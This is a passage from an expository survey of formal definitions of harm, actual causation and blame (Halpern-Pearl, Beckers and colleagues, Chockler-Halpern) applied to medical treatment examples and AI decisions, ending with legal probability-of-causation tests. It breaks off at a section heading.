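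Better information can make the choice of rule unnecessary. With the blood test and λ=2, in every compatible model, treating patients who test negative is better than not treating them by 0.6 to 0.8, and treating patients who test positive is worse by 0.6 to 0.8. All four rules therefore recommend treating only the patients who test negative.

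## What changes when harm is defined through actual causation?

All the decision rules above measure harm by comparing a patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action. Beckers and colleagues, who object to default actions, instead ask whether an action caused an outcome worse than some normal level of wellbeing. Their definition belongs to a family of philosophical accounts on which harming people means causing them to be worse off. According to *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), this view has become a popular alternative to the counterfactual comparative account. The causal view needs a precise definition of "cause".

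### Actual causes

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails in cases of preemption, such as the theft of Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would have stolen if Alice had not. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more general test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Beckers and colleagues use a later version, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which applies the but-for test while holding some other variables at their actual values.

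The definition applies to a single case, with a known causal model and known background factors e. Suppose the agent took action a and the outcome was y. Then A=a rather than A=a' is an actual cause of Y=y rather than Y=y' if three conditions hold:

- AC1: The action and the outcome both occurred, so A(e)=a and Y(e)=y.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that changing the action to a' while holding W at w gives the different outcome y'. In symbols, W(e)=w and Y_{a',w}(e)=y', with y' ≠ y.
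- AC3: No smaller part of A=a meets the first two conditions by itself. (This matters only if the cause combines several events.)

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise it involves a nested counterfactual.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the definition with a story from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let H=1 if he has a heart attack and C=1 if the cannonball hits him. The model has three equations:

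- S = H (his heart stops if he has a heart attack)
- K = 1 if C=1 and S=0 (the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating)
- D = 1 if S=1 or K=1 (he dies if either of these kills him)

H, C, S and D are actually 1, and K is 0. Without the heart attack, K would have been 1 and Batman would have died anyway, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But if K is held at its actual value of 0, he survives without the heart attack. AC2 therefore holds, and the heart attack caused his death. The cannonball did not cause it, because his heart stops whether or not the cannonball hits him.

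This verdict depends on the variables S and K, which record what killed Batman. In a cruder model where D=1 if H=1 or C=1, only the two events together are a cause, since he survives only if both are removed.

Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls Halpern and Pearl's work the most influential account, but adds that nobody has found a universal definition.

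### Harm and strict harm

Beckers and colleagues add a utility function U and a default utility, written u₀ here, below which an outcome can count as harm. Action a harms a person if:

- H1: The outcome is worse than the default, so U(y) < u₀.
- H2: For some alternative action a' and some better outcome y', A=a rather than A=a' caused Y=y rather than Y=y'.

The action *strictly* harms the person if, for the same alternative, a further condition holds:

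- H3: The alternative would not have turned out even worse, so U(y) ≤ U(Y_{a'}(e)). Here nothing is held fixed.

The heart attack meets all three conditions for harm if the default is that Batman is alive. He would also have been dead without it, which is enough to satisfy H3.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them, so Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping golf clubs he had no reason to expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default utility. They consider this a strength, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be assuming different defaults.

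H2 requires a better alternative because the default isn't always achievable. For example, if surgery can only temporarily relieve an incurable disease, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health but does no harm.

Their main AI example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, 8 seconds before it would crash. The manufacturer assumes drivers need 10 seconds to react, so the software steers into a fence instead of alerting the driver, Bob, who suffers a minor injury.

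| Action | Outcome for Bob | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence (actual) | Minor injury | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | Severe injury | 0 |
| Do nothing, holding fixed that the cars did not collide | No injury | 1 |
| Alert Bob, if he is right about his driving | No injury | 1 |

Suppose first that the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the car did not harm Bob, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, it did harm him. The cars did not in fact collide, and if that is held fixed, doing nothing would have left him uninjured. Steering into the fence therefore caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt, which satisfies H2, and H1 holds if the default is no injury. But H3 fails, because doing nothing would really have led to a severe injury. The car therefore harmed Bob without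 strictly harming him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car and back into his lane. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the model as an action turns the harm into strict harm, because alerting him would have given him a utility of 1 instead of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and say only that their definition shows exactly where the two sides disagree.

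Unusually, experiments could help here. Suppose that steering into the fence gives every driver the same minor injury, and that 30% of alerted drivers in a simulator avoid a crash. If Bob resembles the drivers in the simulator, there is a 30% chance that the car strictly harmed him, whichever causal model is true. We can't infer from his injury how he would have reacted to an alert, because every driver would have had the same injury. However, the test results don't matter if the modeller doesn't include alerting Bob as an option.

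### The amount of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper that they expanded in 2026, turn this into a number. If A=a rather than A=a' caused y rather than y', the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min{u₀, U(y')} − U(y)}

The harm of the action is the largest value of this formula over all such alternatives and outcomes, or zero if there are none.

For example, suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The default utility is then 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have tipped more than $5. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

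The default utility can change which action does the least harm. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures 90% of patients (utility 1) and kills 10% (utility 0). The expected harm, averaged over the background factors, is:

| Default utility | Medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (the patient is used to the medicine) | 0 | 0.05 |

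With full health as the default, an agent that minimises harm operates. With the patient's current condition as the default, it never does, however small the risk. (For full health the paper gives 0.5 and 0.1, which don't quite follow from its formula, but the ranking is the same.)

Beckers and colleagues doubt that expected harm is always the right total. In one example, the chance of a fatal crash on a trip is one in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. With a utility of 1 for arriving on time, 0.9 for arriving late and −1,000,000 for dying, driving slowly has a lower expected harm. Yet most people would rather buy a self-driving car that goes at the speed limit. Beckers and colleagues therefore apply a weighting function to the probability of each value of e, which can treat very small risks as zero.

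This may describe people's choices well, but it seems a risky rule for an AI system. The formula weights each value of e separately, so a modeller who divides one dangerous situation into many rare ones could make its calculated harm disappear. A separate proposal adds a penalty if a policy harms some group much more than average. This avoids the problem, but someone must list the groups in advance.

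### The two treatments again

For the two treatments with the same recovery rate, Beckers and colleagues get different figures from Richens and colleagues:

| Action | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

(The paper gives no figure for withholding treatment. The 46% follows from the same reasoning, since half of all patients die untreated and one of the treatments would have saved 92% of them.)

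Beckers and colleagues compare each action with every alternative. They set the default utility to that of recovery because such effective treatments exist. Every death is then below the default, so an action harms exactly the patients whose deaths it causes.

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. Half of those it kills would have died of the disease if untreated, but the drug preempted the disease, just as the heart attack preempted the cannonball. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them, they would have survived without the drug. So the drug caused all of these deaths, and the harm is 20%.

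With treatment 1, 20% of patients also die, but from the disease. Of these, 80% are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived with it. Giving them treatment 1 is a but-for cause of their deaths, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The remaining 4% of patients would have died whatever the doctor did. Beckers and colleagues say that holding any event fixed would not change this, so treatment 1 did not cause those deaths.

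The gap between 16% and 20% comes entirely from preemption. Under the but-for test, treatment 2 would harm only the allergic patients who would have survived with treatment 1 or no treatment, and their share of all patients is again 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The 16% figure depends on an assumption about how potential outcomes are related. Beckers and colleagues suggest assuming that the effects of treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment are independent. That can't be literally true, because everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated. The calculation requires that patients who die after treatment 1 are no more or less likely than others to be allergic to treatment 2. As with robustness and the allergy, trials can't test this assumption.

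The three models of the allergy from earlier show what depends on such assumptions. The table assumes that, among patients who aren't robust, resistance to treatment 1 is unrelated to the allergy:

| Who is allergic | Treatment 2, Richens and colleagues | Treatment 2, Beckers and colleagues | Treatment 1, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who aren't robust | 0% | 20% | 12% |
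| Robust and other patients equally | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Only robust patients | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Without that further assumption, the harm of treatment 1 could be anything from 0 to 20%. If it is 0, everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died after treatment 2.

The figure for treatment 2, by contrast, stays at 20% in every row. It depends only on whether the drug killed the patients who died after taking it, which doctors can often find out, and not on who would have lived untreated. This is an advantage of defining harm through causation. The disadvantage is that killing a patient who was about to die of the disease counts as no less harmful than killing one who would have recovered.

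The 16% also depends on how treatment 2 works. Suppose it attacks the disease in everyone, and allergic patients die of a separate reaction. Patients who took treatment 1 had no such reaction. If we hold that fixed, treatment 2 would have saved even the allergic patients. By AC2, treatment 1 therefore caused all the deaths that followed it, and its harm is 20%. The recovery rates are the same whether or not treatment 2 works this way.

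### The dispute with Richens and colleagues

Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default action, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Withholding treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. This is a fair criticism of an agent that only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues' agent also counts expected utility and withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

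The other main objection is that the but-for test can't handle preemption. Richens and colleagues' path-dependent formula can give the same verdicts as AC2, but only after someone chooses the paths. Halpern's definition makes that choice automatically by searching every set W. Richens and colleagues reply that this search also picks out causes that aren't harms, since they consider causing a bad outcome necessary but not sufficient for harm.

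Beckers and colleagues give the example of a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so by their definition the officer harmed the soldier.

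Beckers and colleagues respond with a simpler case. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told. The victim dies whatever the officer decides, and the definition implies that the officer caused the death in both cases. This sounds right if the officer gave the order but much less so if he didn't. Beckers and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general, suggest that moral norms might separate the two cases, and set it aside. The concession is significant because, under the definition, an AI system in the officer's position would cause the same harm whatever it chose, so the definition could not guide its decision.

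In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice again keeps her golf clubs, but this time Eve robs Bob because he has no club in his hand. Under the definition based on actual causation, Alice harmed Bob if being robbed is worse for him than the default, even though she owed him nothing and didn't know about Eve's plan. Richens and colleagues would say that she merely failed to benefit him.

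They also imagine that Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up with what he had before. If that is the default, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. For it to count, the default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole.

Beckers and colleagues accept both verdicts. They argue that harm is morally neutral, since forest fires also cause it, and that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. This answer is reasonable for describing what happened, but less satisfying when an AI system is supposed to minimise harm. Because failing to act can cause harm, the system would have to prevent robberies even when it had no responsibility to do so, yet it could ignore any damage that someone else was sure to repair.

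Richens and colleagues' strongest objection may be to comparing a treatment with the best alternative in each case. Under this comparison, treatment 1 would harm nobody if treatment 2 did not exist, but it harms 16% of patients once treatment 2 is available, although its effects haven't changed. A third drug that cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, independently of how they respond to the other two, would raise the figure to 19.2%. Richens and colleagues say this standard suits a doctor who can see which drug will work for each patient. Real doctors usually can't, and researchers normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo.

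Despite these differences, Richens and colleagues say that in simple cases strict harm is the same as their own measure, except that it takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and ignores outcomes at or above the default utility. Their claim is correct unless the alternative would have left the person exactly as badly off. The heart attack, for example, is strictly harmful but makes no difference to Batman's utility.

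### Computing harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete. Deciding a problem in the class DP means checking both that one kind of solution exists and that another kind does not. For harm, this means checking that some alternative action and some set W satisfy AC2 and lead to a better outcome, and that no smaller part of the action meets these conditions. Such problems probably take time exponential in the number of variables. With 10 variables that could be held fixed, there are 1,024 possible sets W, and with 50 there are about 10^15.

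Richens and colleagues consider this a serious practical limit. Even their simple model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses and symptom scores, so nobody could list every alternative. Real clinical decisions involve many more variables.

Beckers and colleagues reply that the models people use to assess harm will usually have few variables with few values, so a computer can check every possibility. Policymakers can also simplify larger models, and symmetries between people may reduce the work. They add that the but-for test is often sufficient and much faster. This seems right for an investigator examining one accident, but an AI system evaluating harm at every step of its training would face a much harder problem. Using only the but-for test would speed up the computation, but the two treatments would then tie at 16%.

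Even so, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, calls the definition an appealing starting point. The idea is to write a limit on harm into a system's specification and then use a model of the world to verify that the system stays within it. Such a proof would be only as reliable as the model. For example, a specification that allowed treatments to harm at most 15% of patients would permit treatment 1 under a model in which only patients who aren't robust have the allergy, but forbid it under a model in which robust patients are just as likely to have it, even though both models predict the same recovery rates.

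## Do verdicts of causation and blame depend on the model?

Defining harm through actual causes makes some verdicts independent of who would have lived without treatment, but it can also make verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. Adding a variable can turn an event into a cause of the outcome, even if the old and new models predict the same results for every experiment on the variables they share. Verdicts of blame can change in the same way.

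### Adding variables

In a simple example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. The shorter model contains only the heart attack (H), the cannonball (C) and his death (D), which happens if H=1 or C=1. The longer model adds variables for whether his heart stops (S) and whether the cannonball kills him (K).

| H | C | S | K | D in the longer model | D in the shorter model |
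|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns match, and forcing D to a value affects neither H nor C, so the models agree on every intervention on H, C and D.

The last row shows what actually happened. Under Halpern's definition, the heart attack by itself caused the death in the longer model, because Batman survives without it if we hold K at its actual value of 0. The shorter model has no K, so we can only hold C fixed at its actual value of 1. Batman dies without the heart attack whether or not we hold C fixed, so H=1 is not a cause by itself in this model.

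The harm verdict changes too. Suppose a poisoner had stopped Batman's heart. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, an action harms someone only if it causes the worse outcome, so the poisoner harmed Batman in the longer model but not in the shorter one.

The same thing happens with the two medical treatments. The figure of 20% harmed by treatment 2 relies on a variable for whether the disease killed the patient. If the model includes only the treatment and the outcome, there is nothing to hold fixed. The definition then reduces to the but-for test, under which the two treatments tie at 16%.

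A different definition of causation would not remove this dependence. The shorter model treats H and C identically, so any definition that uses only its equations and the actual values must classify both events the same way. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, which also lets the modeller set other variables to values they did not actually have, each event is a cause in the shorter model, but only the heart attack is a cause in the longer one. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) calls this dependence on the model the most severe issue with Halpern and Pearl's approach.

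### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that the choice of model is partly subjective. They argue that the world determines the equations once someone has picked the variables, but that there is no one correct set of variables. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident must therefore be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair objection to it.

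They offer some guidelines:

- If two events compete as the cause, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them did it. In a shooting with two gunmen, this could be the side on which the bullet entered.
- The values of a single variable must exclude one another. A variable for "what killed Batman", with only the heart attack and the cannonball as values, leaves no room for him to survive, so nothing could count as a cause of his death.
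- Different variables must not be logically linked. One variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly would allow the meaningless intervention of saying it loudly without saying it.
- A variable needs enough values to express the relevant facts. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant, the model must allow the two to give conflicting orders.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that extra variables change a verdict only if they add a new causal route. In the longer Batman model, the new route is that the heart attack prevents the cannonball from killing him.

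Evidence can help, as the guideline about competing causes shows. Suppose the heart attack and the cannonball had killed Batman at the same instant. A model of that story would have K=C, and it too would agree with the shorter model on every intervention on H, C and D. But K would now be 1, and if K is held at 1, Batman dies even without the heart attack, so the heart attack is not a cause by itself. An autopsy could show which of the two stories happened.

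### Stability and normality

A verdict would be more trustworthy if it stopped changing once a model had enough variables. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 definition, the answer to "did A cause B?" can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added, even if each extension of the model preserves all the relationships among the original variables.

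His construction starts with two unrelated events, A=1 and B=1. A modeller then adds a variable X, which is actually 1, such that B would have been 0 if both A and X had been 0. The 2005 definition allows X to be set to 0 when testing whether A caused B, so A now counts as a cause. Adding another variable can cancel the effect of X, so that A no longer counts as a cause. The modeller can repeat these two steps indefinitely.

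Adding variables to a model can change whether an event counts as a cause, but Halpern doesn't consider this a practical problem, because people rarely overlook a variable that matters in ordinary circumstances. He formalises this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. An event then counts as a cause only if the imagined situation without the outcome is at least as normal as what actually happened. Halpern proves that if it is also abnormal for any new variable to depart from its equation, a single event that isn't a cause won't become one, however many variables the modeller adds. He admits that this is a strong assumption.

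The theorems don't cover Halpern's 2015 definition, which holds other variables only at their actual values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* shows that this definition is stricter than the 2005 version, since anything that is part of a cause under it is also a cause under the 2005 version. It is also more stable for single events. The extensions Halpern considers preserve the result of every intervention on the original variables, so a single event that is a cause in the smaller model is also a cause in the larger one. Extending the model can therefore change the verdict on a single event only once, from non-cause to cause.

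But Batman's heart attack underwent that very change, and Halpern's normality assumption would block it. We could make the heart attack a cause only by imagining a cannonball that hits a living man and doesn't kill him, which violates the equation for K. Combining the 2015 definition with this assumption would make verdicts stable but lose the verdict about preemption that the definition was supposed to deliver.

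A normality ranking can also rule out causes that most people reject. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote caused the person to survive, because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. Ranking poisoned coffee as less normal than what happened rules out the antidote as a cause. Halpern thinks it is arguably better to get the same result by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

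Someone still has to decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the word can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, typical cases or statistical frequency. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 1 and would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 1 counts as a cause of the death if treatment 2 is standard practice, but not if hospitals consider treatment 2 abnormal, because giving it would then be less normal than what actually happened. Ranking situations by normality therefore requires much the same choice as setting a default action, which Beckers and colleagues wanted to avoid.

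### Nondeterministic models

According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), many definitions of actual causation make a permissible change to the model and then apply the but-for test, but they differ over which changes are permissible. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that this debate has mostly ignored why anyone should care what happens in a changed model.

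Beckers answers that people are usually unsure whether their model is right. They may have the simplest model that fits the data so far, while the real system allows more possibilities. Removing a causal link gives a less plausible model that allows more of these possibilities. Beckers proposes that one event caused another if the second depends on the first in some suitable model simplified in this way.

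In the Batman case, the method removes the link from K to D. Batman still dies if his heart stops, but otherwise he may live or die. He might have survived without the heart attack, so it was a cause. Beckers restricts which links the modeller can remove. Each removal must completely end some variable's influence on another, preserve every dependence that exists in the actual case, and create as little new dependence as possible.

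Unlike Halpern's definition, this gives a reason for ignoring the cannonball. The verdict still depends on which variables the model includes, because H and C remain interchangeable in the shorter model.

The method requires equations that allow several results. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, generalised Pearl's models to allow this. In a counterfactual case, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes do too, and otherwise it may take any value its equation allows. This rule is open to dispute. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses essentially the same models with a different rule for counterfactuals, and argues that only its own version preserves the predictive power of causal claims.

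Beckers hopes that nondeterministic models will offer a middle ground in the dispute over personalised treatment. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* shows that, without further assumptions, these models allow exactly the same joint distributions of potential outcomes as Pearl's models, so they leave the limits on harm unchanged. But they make it possible to add a new kind of assumption, that no patient's outcome is certain.

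For example, suppose that every patient has at least a 10% chance of recovering and at least a 10% chance of dying, with or without treatment. Applied to the running example, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| Minimum chance of each outcome for every patient | Expected harm of treatment | Chance that a patient who died after treatment would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 100% |
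| 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 30% to 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |

If the minimum is 0.2, every patient must have exactly an 80% chance of recovering with treatment, which determines the amount of harm. A higher minimum would be inconsistent with the trial's results. But the trial can't confirm any of these minimums, and every minimum above 0 is false if treatment 2 always kills people with a certain allergy and never kills anyone else.

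### Blame under uncertainty

Even if everyone agrees on the variables and equations, a verdict about one death can depend on the patient's background factors. Suppose only treatment 2 is in stock, and the model contains only the treatment and the outcome. If a patient who died was robust, the treatment caused the death, because the patient would have recovered without it. Otherwise it didn't, and trials don't show which type the patient was.

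Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to causal models and background factors, which gives a probability that one event caused another. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern had already used this idea to define blame in 2004. They began with a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for an event that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is

responsibility = 1/(n+1)

where n is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1.

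Chockler and Halpern used an early version of the definition of causation, which allows non-actual values, so the heart attack and the cannonball each have a responsibility of 1/2 in the shorter Batman model. In the longer model, the heart attack has a responsibility of 1 and the cannonball has a responsibility of 0.

An agent's degree of blame is its expected responsibility over the models and background factors it considered possible before acting. In the treatment example, this is the probability that treating the patient is a but-for cause of death.

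Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different measure in 2018. Their degree of blameworthiness asks how much more likely the action made the outcome than some alternative would have. For a death, leaving aside what the alternatives would cost the agent, it is the largest value over all alternatives a' of

max{0, P(Y_a=0) − P(Y_a'=0)}

(In the full definition, an alternative counts for less if it would have been costly to the agent.) The table compares the two measures for the three models of the allergy, assuming that the doctor believes the model in question:

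| Who is allergic | Blame for treating | Blame for not treating | Blameworthiness of treating | Blameworthiness of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who aren't robust | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Robust and other patients equally | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Only robust patients | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Blame varies between models because it depends on how each patient's two potential outcomes are paired. If a court averages only over background factors compatible with a death that has already happened, the blame for treating is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the model. Blameworthiness uses only the death rates of 20% and 50%, which a trial can measure, so it is the same in every interventionally equivalent model.

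The choice of variables also affects blame. If each model also includes a variable for what killed the patient, the drug has a responsibility of 1 for every allergic death. The blame for treating is then 0.2 in all three models, the same as the harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition.

Blameworthiness has the advantage that an auditor can check the figures against trial data. It also takes the doctor's knowledge into account. If a test shows that the patient has the allergy and the doctor gives treatment 2 anyway, death is certain, while the chance of death without treatment is 100%, 50% or 0% in the three models. The blameworthiness of treating is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1. This time blameworthiness differs between the models, but so does the proportion of allergic patients who recover untreated, which a hospital can measure in an experiment.

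The blameworthiness measure gives odd results when several agents could each bring about the outcome alone. Suppose two assassins shoot the same person, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither shot changes the probability of death, so the measure assigns neither assassin any blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a more sensible 1/2. The blameworthiness measure also can't distinguish a doctor who chooses treatment 1 from one who chooses treatment 2, because the two treatments have equal death rates.

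### Effects that pass through other agents

An AI system's action often matters because of how people respond to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override its suggestions. If a patient dies, a different suggestion might have saved them, but perhaps only because the clinician would have reacted differently.

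For example, suppose the AI suggests treatment 2, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the AI had suggested no treatment, the clinician would have overruled it and given treatment 1. In the original causal model of the two treatments, 80% of patients who die this way would have survived with treatment 1. Changing the AI's suggestion to no treatment therefore raises the patient's chance of survival from 0 to 80%, even though only 50% of these patients would have survived without treatment.

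Triantafyllou and colleagues isolate the clinician's part in such an effect as follows:

1. Change the AI's suggestion, let everyone respond naturally, and note what the clinician does.
2. Go back to the actual case and note what the AI did.
3. Combine the AI's actual actions with the clinician's actions from step 1, and compute the outcome for the same background factors.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference between this outcome and the actual one. Here the clinician overrides treatment 2 with treatment 1 in step 3, so the effect is again 80%. If the clinician would instead have accepted a suggestion of no treatment, there would be no override in step 3, the patient would die as before, and the effect would be 0.

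Excluding some causal paths, as in Richens and colleagues' answer to preemption, doesn't work as well over several steps. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's suggestions but take over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different first treatment could then trigger a takeover by making the patient critical. The most natural path-based measure holds the AI's actions fixed while the clinician responds, so the patient's condition never changes and the measured effect is always 0.

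Experiments cannot in general determine these effects, because they depend on several counterfactual responses in the same case. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable has a single random number representing luck, and a higher number never gives the variable a lower-ranked value, whatever values its causes take. In the coin example, the assumption permits model 1 and rules out model 2, in which action 1 reverses the coin's effect.

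They prove that the assumption makes the counterfactual version of these effects identifiable, and that it places no restriction on the probability distributions a model can represent. This makes it convenient, but it also means that such data can't refute it. The assumption can also change the results greatly. If the only outcomes are death and recovery, then under the assumption each treatment kills the patients with the lowest 20% of random numbers. Everyone who died after treatment 2 would therefore also have died after treatment 1, and the clinician-specific effect falls from 80% to 0.

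The ranking of outcomes also matters. Suppose the model separates allergic deaths from deaths by disease and ranks allergic deaths above recovery. The patients who die of allergic reactions now have the highest 20% of random numbers. All of them would have survived with treatment 1, so the effect is 100%. This ranking fits the trials equally well, although it looks strange.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments, including a sepsis task, and found that much of an action's effect often passed through other agents. The method was still informative in some cases where its assumptions failed, for instance about how much a simulated clinician trusted the AI. They suggest building these effects into existing methods for assigning responsibility, so that an agent's share could depend on how others responded to it.

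### Alternatives that an agent could have taken

All these measures depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, point out that an intervention can set a variable to a value that nobody was able to bring about. In their example, a system shows an alarm, but the human operator has too little time to abort. Setting "the human aborts" to 1 prevents the accident in the model, which suggests that the human could have prevented it. It is more useful to ask why the operator had so little time.

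One approach adds a second layer to the causal model that lists which variables each agent controls, what the agent can observe, which actions the rules permit and what resources each action uses. Under this approach, an agent could have prevented an outcome only if some sequence of its own permitted actions, within its resources, would have prevented it. A group could have prevented the outcome if its members could have done so by acting together.

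One of their examples is a system that stops only if enough officials approve. Suppose that two of three must approve, nobody does, and a loss follows. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each official a responsibility of 1/2, because any official's approval would have been decisive if one other had approved. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' definition, no official could have prevented the loss alone, but any two together could have.

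The difference would be greater if the deadline for approvals had already passed. In the causal model, the deadline limits what officials can do but doesn't appear in the equation that counts approvals. Each official would still have a responsibility of 1/2 under the older measure, even though no group of officials could have stopped the loss.

The extra layer can be slow to compute. Deciding whether a sequence of limited length would have worked is NP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially in the worst case. But software can log many of the necessary facts, such as permissions, deadlines and what the system displayed, so an investigator can often establish which alternatives an AI system or its operator had. Any conclusion about what would have followed from those alternatives still depends on the causal model.

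## How does liability law decide when the counterfactual is unknown?

A court has to decide whether an injured person gets compensation even when no one knows what would have happened otherwise, whereas researchers can leave that question open. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in cases about drugs, radiation and asbestos, and they have several ways to reach a verdict.

### The but-for test in court

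In an ordinary injury case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the injury. Australian law requires the claimant to show this on the balance of probabilities (*Causality and Association*, 2007). American courts ask whether the conduct was "more likely than not" a but-for cause. Both standards mean a probability above 50%.

Suppose an AI system takes an action that raises a patient's risk of a certain injury from 10% to 20%, and that a perfect randomised trial has established both figures. Out of every 100 patients, 20 suffer the injury with the action and 10 without it. The trial doesn't show whether those 10 are among the 20:

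| How the two groups overlap | Injured either way | Injured only with the action | Injured only without it | Chance that a patient injured after the action would have been spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| By chance | 2 | 18 | 8 | 90% |
| Not at all | 0 | 20 | 10 | 100% |

The chance that an injured patient would have been spared, called the probability of causation, therefore lies anywhere from 50% to 100%. *The Probability of Causation* gives the lower limit as 1 − 1/RR, where the relative risk (RR) is the risk with the action divided by the risk without it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes this uncertainty as irreducible even with the best possible data on an action's effects.

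If the relative risk is above 2, the lower limit is above 50%, so some courts accept this as proof of causation. Schachtman Law (2011), a defence lawyer's website, lists American examples. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder that some people developed after a swine flu vaccination, a federal court in California held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to prove causation. The patient in the example would narrowly miss this threshold, because a relative risk of exactly 2 gives a lower limit of only 50%.

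The doubling rule is much weaker as a reason to reject a claim. If the action raised the risk from 10% to 15%, the probability of causation would be between 33% and 100%, so the data wouldn't show that causation is unlikely. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, makes the same point. Trial data can put the probability of causation below 50% only if more than half of all patients would suffer the injury anyway.

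Courts disagree about whether proving causation requires a doubling of the risk. According to Schachtman Law, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law does require it. In *Seltsam*, an Australian case about asbestos and kidney cancer, the relative risk was below 2, but the judge accepted that epidemiological evidence could help prove causation when combined with other evidence.

### Harm that comes sooner

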